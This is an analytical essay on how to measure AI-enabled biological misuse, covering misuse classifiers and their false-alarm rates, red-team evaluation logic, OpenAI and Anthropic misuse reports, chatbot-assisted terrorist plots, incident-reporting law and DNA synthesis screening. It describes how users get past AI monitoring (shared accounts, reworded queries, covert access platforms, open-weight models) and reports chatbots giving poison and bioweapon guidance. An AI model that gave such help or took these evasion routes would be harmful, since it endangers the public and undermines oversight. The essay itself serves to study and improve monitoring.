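Doctors can discover such mistakes because they eventually see the real outcomes. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs that US regulators approved early based on a surrogate did not win full approval after trials that measured clinical outcomes. Even so, the medical reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

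### Why the condition cannot be tested without attacks

To test the Prentice condition, researchers need records of both the surrogate and the true outcome, with and without the treatment, and enough outcomes to compare. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* (Callegaro and Tibaldi, 2019) shows that the usual test can fail when outcomes are scarce. In its simulated trials of 5,000 people, the surrogate was designed to capture the vaccine's entire effect. When the vaccine was about 95% effective, the test wrongly indicated in 34% of trials that the surrogate had missed part of that effect. A more flexible model corrected most of these errors, but it still had roughly 130 infections per trial to work with.

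They also split a simulated dataset into groups of 20 people. In groups where nobody fell ill, the standard method estimated the vaccine's effect as zero with a variance of more than two billion, which made the estimate useless. Two other methods gave usable estimates by adding a mild assumption about the likely size of the effect. Because these groups had no infections, that assumption determined the answer, much as prior beliefs did in the earlier examples with zero counts.

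The public record of AI-enabled biological attacks resembles the group in which nobody fell ill, so it cannot show that the surrogate predicts attacks. An analyst might still conclude that the surrogate had passed, because the data would contain no sign that AI users and non-users with the same surrogate value face different risks.

Statisticians can also compare whole trials instead of individual people. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this idea to companies that test changes to AI products before release. A company looks at many past changes and compares their effects on a test score with their effects on real users. If the two are closely correlated, it can rely on the score for the next change of the same kind. His numerical illustration assumes 200 past launches. In 183 real experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, the relationship was so weak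 that his rule required a live test for every change.

A biological version would need many model releases, each with a measured change in the attack rate. There are too few recorded attacks to measure those changes, so researchers could not use the comparison to tell a good test from a useless one. Schultzberg adds that once a company relies on scores alone, it stops collecting the outcomes that would show whether the relationship between scores and outcomes has changed. His remedy is to test some randomly chosen changes live anyway, which nobody could responsibly do with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

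### Whether a flag identifies a dangerous person

A flag is an alert that a monitoring system or a reviewer raises about someone. People cite flags as evidence for two separate claims: that a particular person is dangerous and that a model evaluation was right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in a million is planning an attack. The monitoring system flags 90% of such people, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 0.9 plotters on average and about 1,000 innocent people. The share of flags that are real is

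0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,100

A flag is still strong evidence in the sense that it is 900 times as likely for a plotter as for anyone else. It raises the probability that the person is a plotter from one in a million to one in 1,100, which may justify a closer look but is far too low to justify an accusation.

| Change to the example | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 1,112 |
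| The system catches every plotter | 1 in 1,001 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 1 in 112 |
| Ten users in a million are plotters | 1 in 112 |
| A second, independent check is equally accurate | 1 in 2.2 |

Better sensitivity barely strengthens a flag as evidence, because nearly all flags are false alarms. Requiring a second check to agree helps far more, though the two checks together catch only 81% of plotters. The second check also has to make different mistakes from those the original system makes. A reviewer who reads the same conversation may wrongly suspect a virology student for the same reason the system did.

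### Whether the rate of flags shows that an evaluation was right

In this example, a large number of flags doesn't make up for the weakness of each one. If the number of plotters doubled, the expected number of flags among a million users would rise from about 1,001 to 1,002, while chance typically moves a count of that size by about 32. Even if the company knew its false-alarm rate exactly, it would need about 7.6 billion users, nearly the population of the world, to detect the doubling by the standard of proof used earlier for attacks. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.10009% would raise the count as much as the doubling.

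The general measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(observed flags | evaluation right) / P(observed flags | evaluation wrong)

Suppose an evaluation found that a new model gives large uplift, and flags rise by half after its release. Such a rise might be 80% likely if the evaluation was right, but it might be 60% likely even if it was wrong, because a new model attracts users and its maker may have installed a more cautious filter. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.33, so someone who was 50% confident in the evaluation should become 57% confident.

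The ratio is also low because the evaluation measures how much a model can help, while flags mostly record what people ask for. A model that gives plotters useless answers may receive as many dangerous questions as one that gives them good answers.

Evidence that someone had received real help would be stronger. Suppose investigators are looking for an untrained person who got past a step only with a model's help, and would have a 30% chance of finding one if the evaluation was right and a 3% chance if it was wrong. Finding one would raise confidence in the evaluation from 50% to 91%, while finding none would lower it only to 42%.

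In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of the models themselves. Suppose a testing procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A test that produces no harmful output is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the procedure draws harmful output from 90% of both kinds, a test that produces none is no evidence either way. Kaur therefore wants testers to measure their success rate on a model they know has the dangerous ability. A company could similarly test its monitoring by having people pose as plotters, but real plotters may ask different questions.

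### Five tests for any signal

The nuclear programme, the Prentice condition and the false-alarm calculation suggest five tests for judging a signal. The table applies them to reactor event reports and to the FBI's count of anthrax hoaxes in the late 1990s.

| Test | Reactor event reports | Anthrax hoaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the chain | On the path, with a calculated chance of core damage | Off the path, since a hoaxer needs no pathogen |
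| Specificity to harmful intent | Not needed, as a fault is dangerous whatever its cause | Low, as most hoaxers want to frighten people |
| Known denominator | Yes, the number of working reactors | No |
| Stable detection effort | Mostly, with documented changes | Doubtful, as publicity may have increased reporting |
| Resistance to actors who adapt | Not needed, as equipment does not adapt | Low, as hoaxers imitate one another |

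How strong a signal is as evidence depends on where in the chain it occurs. A late signal is strong evidence about the person involved, but late signals are scarce. In the invented chain, without AI, eight people finished planning each decade, but only 0.4 on average finished the laboratory work. An analyst who adds early and late signals together with equal weight will mostly be counting the early ones.

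Specificity to harmful intent matters because most biological knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Measuring specificity requires knowing how often innocent people produce the same signal. Without that rate, nobody can calculate what share of flags involve harmful intent, however alarming some of them look.

Turning a count of flags into a rate requires a known denominator. Five hundred flags could come from one million users or a hundred million, and a company that doubles its users should expect about twice as many false alarms. The number of users is the right denominator for a claim about how common plotters are, and the number of conversations is the right one for a claim about how often the system raises an alert.

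Detection effort has to stay stable, or analysts must be able to correct for changes in it. The NRC began including earthquake risk in its calculations for all broken equipment in 2018, and high winds in 2020. With either addition, a fault that would not have counted before can now cross the threshold. The NRC publishes the dates of these changes, so readers can allow for them. When an AI company retrains a filter without announcing it, outsiders may mistake the resulting change in the number of flags for a change in users' behaviour.

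Resistance to adaptation is the hardest test to pass, because a signal can lose its value once the people it is meant to catch know about it. They may reword their questions, divide a project among several accounts or move to a model that runs on their own computers. To look for reworded questions, a company can have people review a random sample of the conversations its filter did not flag. This review will not reveal users who have left, so a fall in flags could mean that fewer people are planning attacks or that the more careful ones have gone elsewhere.

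## Misuse attempts detected by AI companies and police

AI companies can read requests that outside researchers and governments ordinarily don't see. Police deal with far fewer people, but they learn much more about each one because they can seize a suspect's phone, search his home and question him. More of both kinds of evidence became public in the second half of 2026, through newspaper reporting on OpenAI in July, Anthropic's misuse report in September and a study of terrorist plots in October.

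### How a company comes to see an attempt

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores requests and replies and can block an exchange or alert the company's staff. It must be very selective because of the volume of requests. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion a day, according to Digi24, so wrongly flagging even one in a million would raise 2,500 false alarms daily. A company can reduce that number by flagging only the most explicit requests, but then it misses people who describe their work in ordinary scientific terms. Some customers also use zero data retention, which means the company does not keep their conversations, so there is little to review later.

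An employee may then read the flagged conversation and perhaps the rest of the account. A Ukrainian news report, Главком's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів*, reports that OpenAI passes conversations about harming others to its staff, who can in some cases inform the police. The reviewer knows what the user typed, but often not who the user is or what they did next. Several people may also use one account. In a case Anthropic describes, a single account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

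A few alerts lead to a full investigation, in which staff link accounts to one another and to institutions. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The applicants planned to do the research at a military institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that let dozens of life scientists covertly access AI models from countries Anthropic does not serve. The number of cases a company finds therefore depends partly on how many investigators it has and which alerts they pursue.

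Once a company bans an account, it can no longer observe the user. The operator of that platform returned within days under new identities. A less experienced user might give up or switch to a competitor's model, and the company that banned him would not know which.

As a last step, a company may refer a case to the police. OpenAI says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. This rule protects the privacy of the many people who ask alarming questions for harmless reasons. But someone in the early stages of a plot poses no imminent risk, so the police will mostly hear about people who are nearly ready to act or who announce what they want to do. If officers do investigate, the company may never learn what they found. An analyst trying to validate an evaluation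 would therefore need the conversation from the company and the outcome from the police.

These losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people seriously want a chatbot's help with a biological weapon. If 70% of them use a monitored service, the classifier flags 60% of those, and reviewers recognise half of the flagged conversations as serious, the company bans 210 people. If it refers one in ten of them to the police, the police hear about 21. Better training could let reviewers recognise all the flagged conversations as serious, and bans would then double to 420 even though the same number of people had sought help.

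### The ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). ChatGPT answered at least some of the questions with instructions that a high school student could follow, and specialists in biology and terrorism who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities.

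Most of the queries concerned poisons, according to OpenAI. Poisoning is an old crime that usually has one intended victim and needs no living organism. Mediafax's Romanian summary of the *WSJ* report describes one user who asked about ricin and said something about killing their parents. That may have been a real threat to two people, but it is almost no help in judging the risk of an epidemic. Other queries, from early 2026, were closer to what people usually fear from biological weapons. One user, for instance, asked how to alter a virus so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine.

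Nobody established what these people intended. Mediafax reports that users also asked Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions, and that people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether users were really trying to make weapons or testing what the chatbots would say.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said that it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. This reply is compatible with the newspaper's account, since a company can find and ban users after its model has answered their questions.

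If the few hundred users numbered 500 and each sent 20 such requests over a year, they would account for about one in 90 million ChatGPT requests. This small fraction could mean that few people ask or that OpenAI finds few of those who do. Comparing these users with all ChatGPT users would be better than comparing requests. The period is also uncertain, because Pearl places the queries in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onwards. If Pearl is right, the yearly rate would be several times higher.

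The newspaper's sources also describe a broader increase in questions about mass violence. More people may have been asking, but OpenAI also made several changes at about the time the increase would have begun. According to Digi24, it set up a system in 2025 to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons, which would have raised the count even if no more people were asking. The company also released GPT-5 that summer, and a better model attracts more questions of every kind. According to The Decoder, executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

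The GPT-5 episode comes close to a public check on an internal evaluation. OpenAI rated the model high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. The company still lowered the rating that autumn, according to The Decoder. The specialists' later verdict supports the original rating of the model's knowledge and shows that the safeguards let some of that knowledge through. It doesn't show that anyone became more able to make a weapon. Novices in the Active Site laboratory trial also received plenty of advice, and few finished. None of these accounts describes a user who produced anything.

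### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers far fewer people in much more detail. The company wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might have been misused to develop biological weapons. It did not name any researchers, institutions or countries. It described the users as working scientists and did not accuse them of intending harm.

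| Research | What the safeguards stopped | What Claude still did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on a mosquito-borne virus, for work at a military institute | Every exchange tied to the original request | Later edited research documents and wrote much of the access platform's code |
| Bird flu experiments planned over several weeks | Use of the stronger models | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing, on models from the weakest class |
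| Grant application on poxviruses | Nothing | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them | Very little | Helped with a project whose stated aim was new medicines |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Very little | Helped with the research and with progress reports that the user wanted kept vague |

Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices away from information on known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, which explains the pattern in the table. The classifier blocked the request closest to what it was built to stop, and it kept the bird flu researcher from using stronger models. The venom and toxin projects involved new compounds that could become either drugs or poisons, and the classifier let most of that work through by design. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't identify intent in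 such fields, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

All five users were experts, apparently with institutional backing. Most uplift evaluations instead try to measure whether a model could make a person with little training dangerous. A virologist with a laboratory and colleagues is already past the point where most of Active Site's participants failed, and wants a model to save time, check an analysis or suggest the next experiment. The five cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether novice evaluations are right, even though both involve the same classifier and the same fears.

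The detected cases provide a little more evidence about evaluations of help for experts. Tests had found that Anthropic's 2025 models could give experts little help with dangerous research. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two models of that generation, and investigators judged that the help gained was limited and mostly clerical. The test results agreed with a real user's experience, which is rare in this field. But the same company made both judgments, and its investigators relied partly on what they already believed the models could do.

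The poxvirus application is harder to interpret. Opus 5, a much newer model, wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan in about an hour. To call this uplift, an analyst would need to know how good the application was and how long the scientist would have taken without help. An application is also several steps from any laboratory result.

None of the biological misuse cases Anthropic has published involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families. Anthropic introduced its tightest restrictions for those models, so the cases can't be used to check the evaluations that worried it most. The restrictions may have kept away people seeking to misuse the models, those people may have preferred models that answered more freely, or Anthropic may have missed them.

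Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the virus research. Weber knows state programmes well and could be right. Scientists in a covert programme might not know its purpose, as many employees of the Soviet Biopreparat network did not. The published evidence, however, shows dual-use research and concealed access to AI models, and scientists in a blocked country would have a reason to conceal their access even if their work was harmless.

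Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern use its models for significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls. It wrote that they were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases support the narrower claim much better than a claim of imminent threats, though readers have to trust Anthropic's account of who the users were.

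The report also describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, in which Anthropic found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. This count deserves more attention than it has received because it covers a defined group over a defined period, while the five cases are a selection. If Anthropic repeated the search in the same way every month, a rise from 35 to about 52 would meet the standard of proof applied earlier to attacks, and it could do so in a single month instead of the decades or centuries needed for attacks. That assumes the efforts are independent and that each month brings a new set, which is doubtful when research projects last for years. The rise would also show only that more of this research involved Claude, since the same laboratories might have been doing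 it all along.

The five cases can't be used to measure a trend. All five involved someone getting around Anthropic's regional restrictions, so a scientist in a country the company serves could have done identical work without attracting the same suspicion. In the last two cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on location. It also found or closed four of the five in May 2026, although its report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. That is probably because investigators were looking especially hard that month, rather than because dangerous research peaked then.

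### Plots in police and court records

Police records concern people who wanted to hurt someone, or whom investigators accuse of wanting to. On 28 October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published a study of AI-assisted plots by extremists, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The study counts "at least eleven" such plots in Europe and North America since early 2025 and says that it analyses twelve. Twelve is the better number for the size of the dataset because eleven is a minimum.

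The study opens with a case from late August, when police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the planning. Most details remain secret, which is a typical difficulty. Researchers can record that the case allegedly involves a chatbot, but not yet whether the teenager asked it for a map, a manifesto or a weapon, or whether the answer was useful.

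The twelve plots in ICCT's study are few compared with the total number of terrorism cases. The Times of Israel's *EU warns of chilling new terror menace* (2026) reports that Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, about half of them foiled or failed, and 486 arrests. Dividing twelve by 45 would not give the share of plots that involve AI, because ICCT's study also covers North America and spans nearly two years. But Europol's figures show that there are enough cases to calculate that share if police recorded in every case whether suspects used a chatbot. Without records of the cases in which police looked for chatbot use and found none, an increase in AI-assisted plots could simply reflect wider use of chatbots in general.

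Interviews can reveal AI use that never appears in published court records. Antonia Juelich, a specialist in terrorism and technology, spoke to former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Her study for a University of Cambridge programme draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees described both main factions using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews of past missions. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek among the tools. According to ICCT, jihadist groups have also given their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

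Earlier analysts thought jihadists were slow to adopt AI, so an active armed group apparently did much of this without outsiders noticing. That is useful evidence about how likely such activity is to be detected, though former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and nobody has matched their stories with the companies' records. The interviews will also be hard to repeat, because Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade before people would talk to her about this.

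In one story from the interviews, a faction asked a chatbot how to jump trenches on motorcycles. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major ai chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Pearl remarks that a good book on motocross would probably have helped as much. His objection is fair, because uplift depends on what the fighters could have learned elsewhere. The deaths also resemble the laboratory problem, since advice got the group to the point of trying but the fighters still had to learn the physical skill themselves.

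Juelich calls the group's use of AI "conventional", though some former members told her it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. She reasonably takes this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, but the group apparently dropped the idea, and considering such weapons falls far short of having a programme.

### Toxin cases with an alleged chatbot

The Indian ricin case is the nearest thing to an AI-assisted biological plot that police or prosecutors have brought to court. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad on 7 November 2025 after a tip-off and found pistols and ammunition, according to The Federal's *Ricin terror plot*. They said he had begun preliminary work towards making ricin and had surveyed crowded places in three cities. They were still investigating whether he had made any ricin.

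India's National Investigation Agency has since charged him and two other men. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports the agency's claims that he had turned his home into a secret laboratory and that all three worked under foreign handlers linked to Islamic State. In August 2026 a special court refused the doctor bail. It reasoned that a professional doctor must have known how serious ricin was, according to Chavda (2026) in the Gujarati news report *અમદાવાદ*. The bail ruling did not decide his guilt, and IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* stresses that no court has tested the charges.

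The evidence about the chatbot is much weaker. The business magazine Inc. cites an Indian Express report that officials had recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history. The agency's statement on the charges, as the Hindustan Times reports it, doesn't mention a chatbot. Investigators may have found searches that proved intent without believing that the answers helped him, and prosecutors often use a suspect's internet history to prove intent. If the handlers existed, he also had human advisers, which would make any contribution from the chatbot even harder to isolate.

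A tip-off led the police to him, and no account credits OpenAI with an alert. His conversations could have looked unremarkable, since a doctor has ordinary reasons to ask about poisons, or a classifier may have flagged him and nobody followed up. Comparing what he typed with what OpenAI's system recorded at the time would give researchers one data point on the system's sensitivity.

A second case is a civil lawsuit with no link to terrorism. Akila News' *પતિને ઝેર આપવાના કાવતરામાં ChatGPT નો ઉપયોગ!* (2026) reports that a North Carolina man who fell seriously ill in September 2025 has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He claims that his wife used ChatGPT to plan to poison him with a plant toxin. These are one party's allegations against a wealthy company, and no court has ruled on them. If they are true, the case belongs with the poison queries that made up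 most of the Wall Street Journal's count.

Both cases involve toxins rather than organisms that can spread. Toxins are broadly classed as biological weapons, so both cases could be listed as "AI-enabled biological attacks" and make it look as if the feared event had begun to happen. Making a toxin avoids most of the difficulties of growing a pathogen and keeping it alive. An increase in such cases would be a serious matter for the police but weak evidence about pandemics.

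### From bombs to biology

Conventional plots can answer some questions that biological evaluations leave open. They show that violent people consult chatbots and trust the answers enough to act on them, and that at least some get past refusals. The plots are also frequent enough to count, and their outcomes are often visible within days.

Detected plots could also provide a modest test of evaluations. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism put more than 2,300 requests, based on real terrorism cases, to 27 AI models. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced usable information. (ICCT describes the result as a third of the models, which is less plausible.) LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* gives safety ratings of 98 out of 100 for Claude, 90 for Gemini, 86 for ChatGPT and 83 for Grok, although the researchers tested a more advanced version of Claude than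 of the others. If such ratings predict anything, plotters should get more help from the low-rated models. Twelve plots are too few to check this, especially as the most popular chatbot will turn up most often whatever its rating. Researchers could check it with a few hundred plots and a record of what each suspect asked and received.

The results would still cover only planning. In a case from the weapons section of Anthropic's report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and then test-fired one. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Rocket makers can see the same day that a rocket missed, but someone growing cells in an incubator may wait weeks to find out that they died, and may never know which of a dozen steps went wrong. AI advice could be more useful for biology, because the user needs more help with diagnosis,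 or less useful, because he can't describe the problem well enough to get that help.

Investigators would also learn very little from finding a chatbot on a future biological plotter's phone, because most plotters will have one for conventional tasks involving routes, vehicles and money.

### How the signals do on the five tests

The table applies the five tests for a partial signal to the three main sources of evidence.

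| Test | Users OpenAI flagged | Research Anthropic found | AI-assisted plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the chain | Early, mostly questions | Planning and analysis, with no proof that a weapon was the aim | Often late, but mainly useful for other weapons |
| Specificity to harmful intent | Low | Unknown | High where a court has convicted, lower for allegations |
| Known denominator | Requests but not users | A defined group and month for the search, none for the five cases | Partial, from totals of attacks and arrests |
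| Stable detection effort | No | No | Doubtful, as it depends on which devices police search and what they publish |
| Resistance to actors who adapt | Low | Low | Moderate, as a seized device may reveal the use of any model |

False alarms are more common in biology than in many other kinds of misuse, because so many harmless people ask alarming questions. Some are curious after a film or a news story, some write thrillers, and others ask as part of their work. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before release, and the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. A company can exclude the accounts of testers it hired, but it can't so easily exclude journalists, academics and rival organisations, who often test chatbots without announcing themselves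 and deliberately write the most dangerous requests they can think of. Public concern probably prompts more of this testing, so press coverage of a threat can increase the number of apparent misuse attempts that the press then reports.

Public databases of AI incidents can repeat this confusion. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write entries from news stories. It warns readers not to treat the entries as its official views. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) covers safety tests by hired experts. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the July reporting on ChatGPT, in which nobody had established the users' intent. A third entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture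 Weapons* (2026), concerns actual attacks and deaths, mainly involving bombs. A monthly count of the database's entries on biological weapons would therefore mostly measure what newspapers wrote about. The entries help readers find the underlying stories, but anyone who wants to count misuse attempts has to read those stories and sort them by hand.

The most serious weakness of company data is that users who switch to another company's model disappear from it. After the bans, the platform in Anthropic's first case began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic could see this only because the developer had used Claude to write some of the code. If he had used another model for that too, Anthropic would have seen only a fall in dangerous requests.

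Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer cannot see what they ask it. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, the model with the worst result was an open-weight one with its safeguards removed, and it answered every request. Many plotters will still use the most convenient chatbot, as the Boko Haram interviews suggest, but those who take the trouble to set up a private model are likely to be more careful and more capable than average. Over time, the users whom companies can observe may therefore become less representative of the most dangerous plotters. Anthropic similarly says that open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated user.

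As open-weight models improve, their users will have less reason to return to monitored services. Only police, intelligence services or interviews such as Juelich's could then reveal what those users were doing.

Outsiders also see only what companies choose to publish. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel. OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 described romance scams, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Five months later, the public learned about the users who had asked for poisons and pathogens, and it learned this from the newspaper's sources. Both companies may have had good reasons to withhold details, which could identify innocent scientists or teach others what to ask. But they also have interests to protect, since a disclosure can make a company look vigilant,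 support its case for restricting rivals or foreign users, or embarrass it in front of customers. One well-documented case is still enough to show that something happens, but cases selected this way can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### What companies have to report

OpenAI broke no federal rule when it kept the July cases to itself. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) confirms that no federal statute requires AI companies to restrict or report questions about making weapons. Each company decides which conversations are serious enough to refer, so even an accurate count of referrals would reflect different thresholds at different companies.

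Some American states have gone further than Congress in requiring AI developers to report incidents, but their rules mostly address accidents and disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and certain failures of control over a model. It does not clearly cover a model giving a user useful help with obtaining a pathogen unless harm follows. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

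The European Union's rules have a similar gap. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a foiled biological plot may not qualify. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring companies to report attempts. Under it, hosting services must inform the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Legislators wrote that provision for services that store what users upload, and it is less clear how far it covers private chatbot conversations.

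According to CybersecAsia, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological ones, within seven days. Developers would also have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious within 48 hours. If Congress passes the bill, the value of the resulting figures will depend heavily on how regulators define an incident. If they count every flagged conversation, the authorities would receive too many reports about curious students and undercover journalists, while counting only cases that led to harm would add almost nothing to the present record. The most useful rule for measuring misuse would require companies to report attempts that reviewers had confirmed by a common standard, along with the number of users and the dates of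 any changes to their classifiers. These reports would still leave out everyone using a private model, but many of those people would eventually need physical materials, some of which come from suppliers who keep their own records.

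## Flagged orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order hold some of the most useful records of this kind. A biologist who needs a gene can send a company the sequence as text and receive the physical DNA about a week later. In 2002 scientists in New York built infectious poliovirus from DNA they had bought, showing that the same service could supply the parts of a virus. Many providers now practise synthesis screening, which means checking both the sequence ordered and who the customer is. A flagged order is one that the sequence check has picked out for a closer look.

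### From order to delivery

*Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by the American research consortium EBRC on workshops with DNA providers and officials, describes the usual screening procedure. The provider first checks the customer's identity, for instance by comparing their email address with the institution they name. Software then compares the ordered DNA with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, an employee asks what the DNA is for and looks for evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as published research, a grant or approval from a safety committee.

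If the answers are satisfactory, the provider ships the order. Otherwise it should refuse, and it may also tell the authorities. In the United States this usually means contacting a weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the local FBI field office, who can advise the provider but will not necessarily open an investigation.

| Stage | What the record can contain | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Name, institution, address, payment details | Provider |
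| Sequence check | The sequence, the software version and the result | Provider, and sometimes the company that runs the software |
| Follow-up | The customer's explanation and supporting documents | Provider, with approvals also held by the customer's institution |
| Refusal | The decision and the reason for it | Provider |
| Referral | The report and anything investigators find | Provider and FBI for the report, FBI for the findings |

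The provider therefore knows almost everything except whether a suspicious customer was dangerous. The FBI may find that out, but it usually sees only the orders that providers report to it. Not every provider keeps all of these records, and those that do use different formats.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* points out that the manufacturer of a benchtop synthesizer sells a machine and often its chemicals, while the customer makes the DNA in their own laboratory. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but nobody outside the laboratory learns what it prints unless the machine screens each job.

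### Why a flagged order looks like a good signal

A DNA order comes later in the attack chain than most chatbot queries and marks a move from collecting information to obtaining materials, which makes it especially useful for detecting uplift in planning. In the invented chain described earlier, an analyst who counted the people reaching the laboratory could detect AI's help with planning in under four years, while one who counted successful attacks would need about 150. Nobody can watch private laboratories, but some of the people who get that far would have to order DNA first, and the order would be on record even if their cells later died.

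An order also comes with a name, a payment and a delivery address. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, reports that its authors and their research partners compared more than 200 other possible places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A pipette order reveals little because almost every laboratory buys pipettes, but a DNA sequence can show whether the customer wants part of the smallpox virus or a gene for a fluorescent protein.

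Paying for an order shows little commitment, because a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, according to IFP. The name on the order may also belong to someone else. EBRC found that a senior researcher often opens an account and shares the password with the whole laboratory, and workshop participants thought it would be extremely difficult to stop this. They preferred to make the account holder responsible for knowing who had ordered what. The account holder's records would help an investigator after an attack, but an analyst couldn't use them to count how many people had placed suspicious orders.

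### What is public about flags, refusals and referrals

The most useful public figure for the flag rate comes from the developers of SecureDNA, a free screening system. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 0.85% of more than 150,000 real orders from providers in the United States, Europe and China matched a controlled organism or a human virus. Many of those matches were harmless or unregulated. The figure covers one tool and one set of orders, and a provider with many virologist customers would probably see a higher rate.

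SecureDNA raises an alert for any match to its database but recommends refusal only for some categories, such as controlled viruses and genes for controlled toxins, so even this figure is not a rate of refusals. A scientist with the right authorisation can still receive sequences in these categories.

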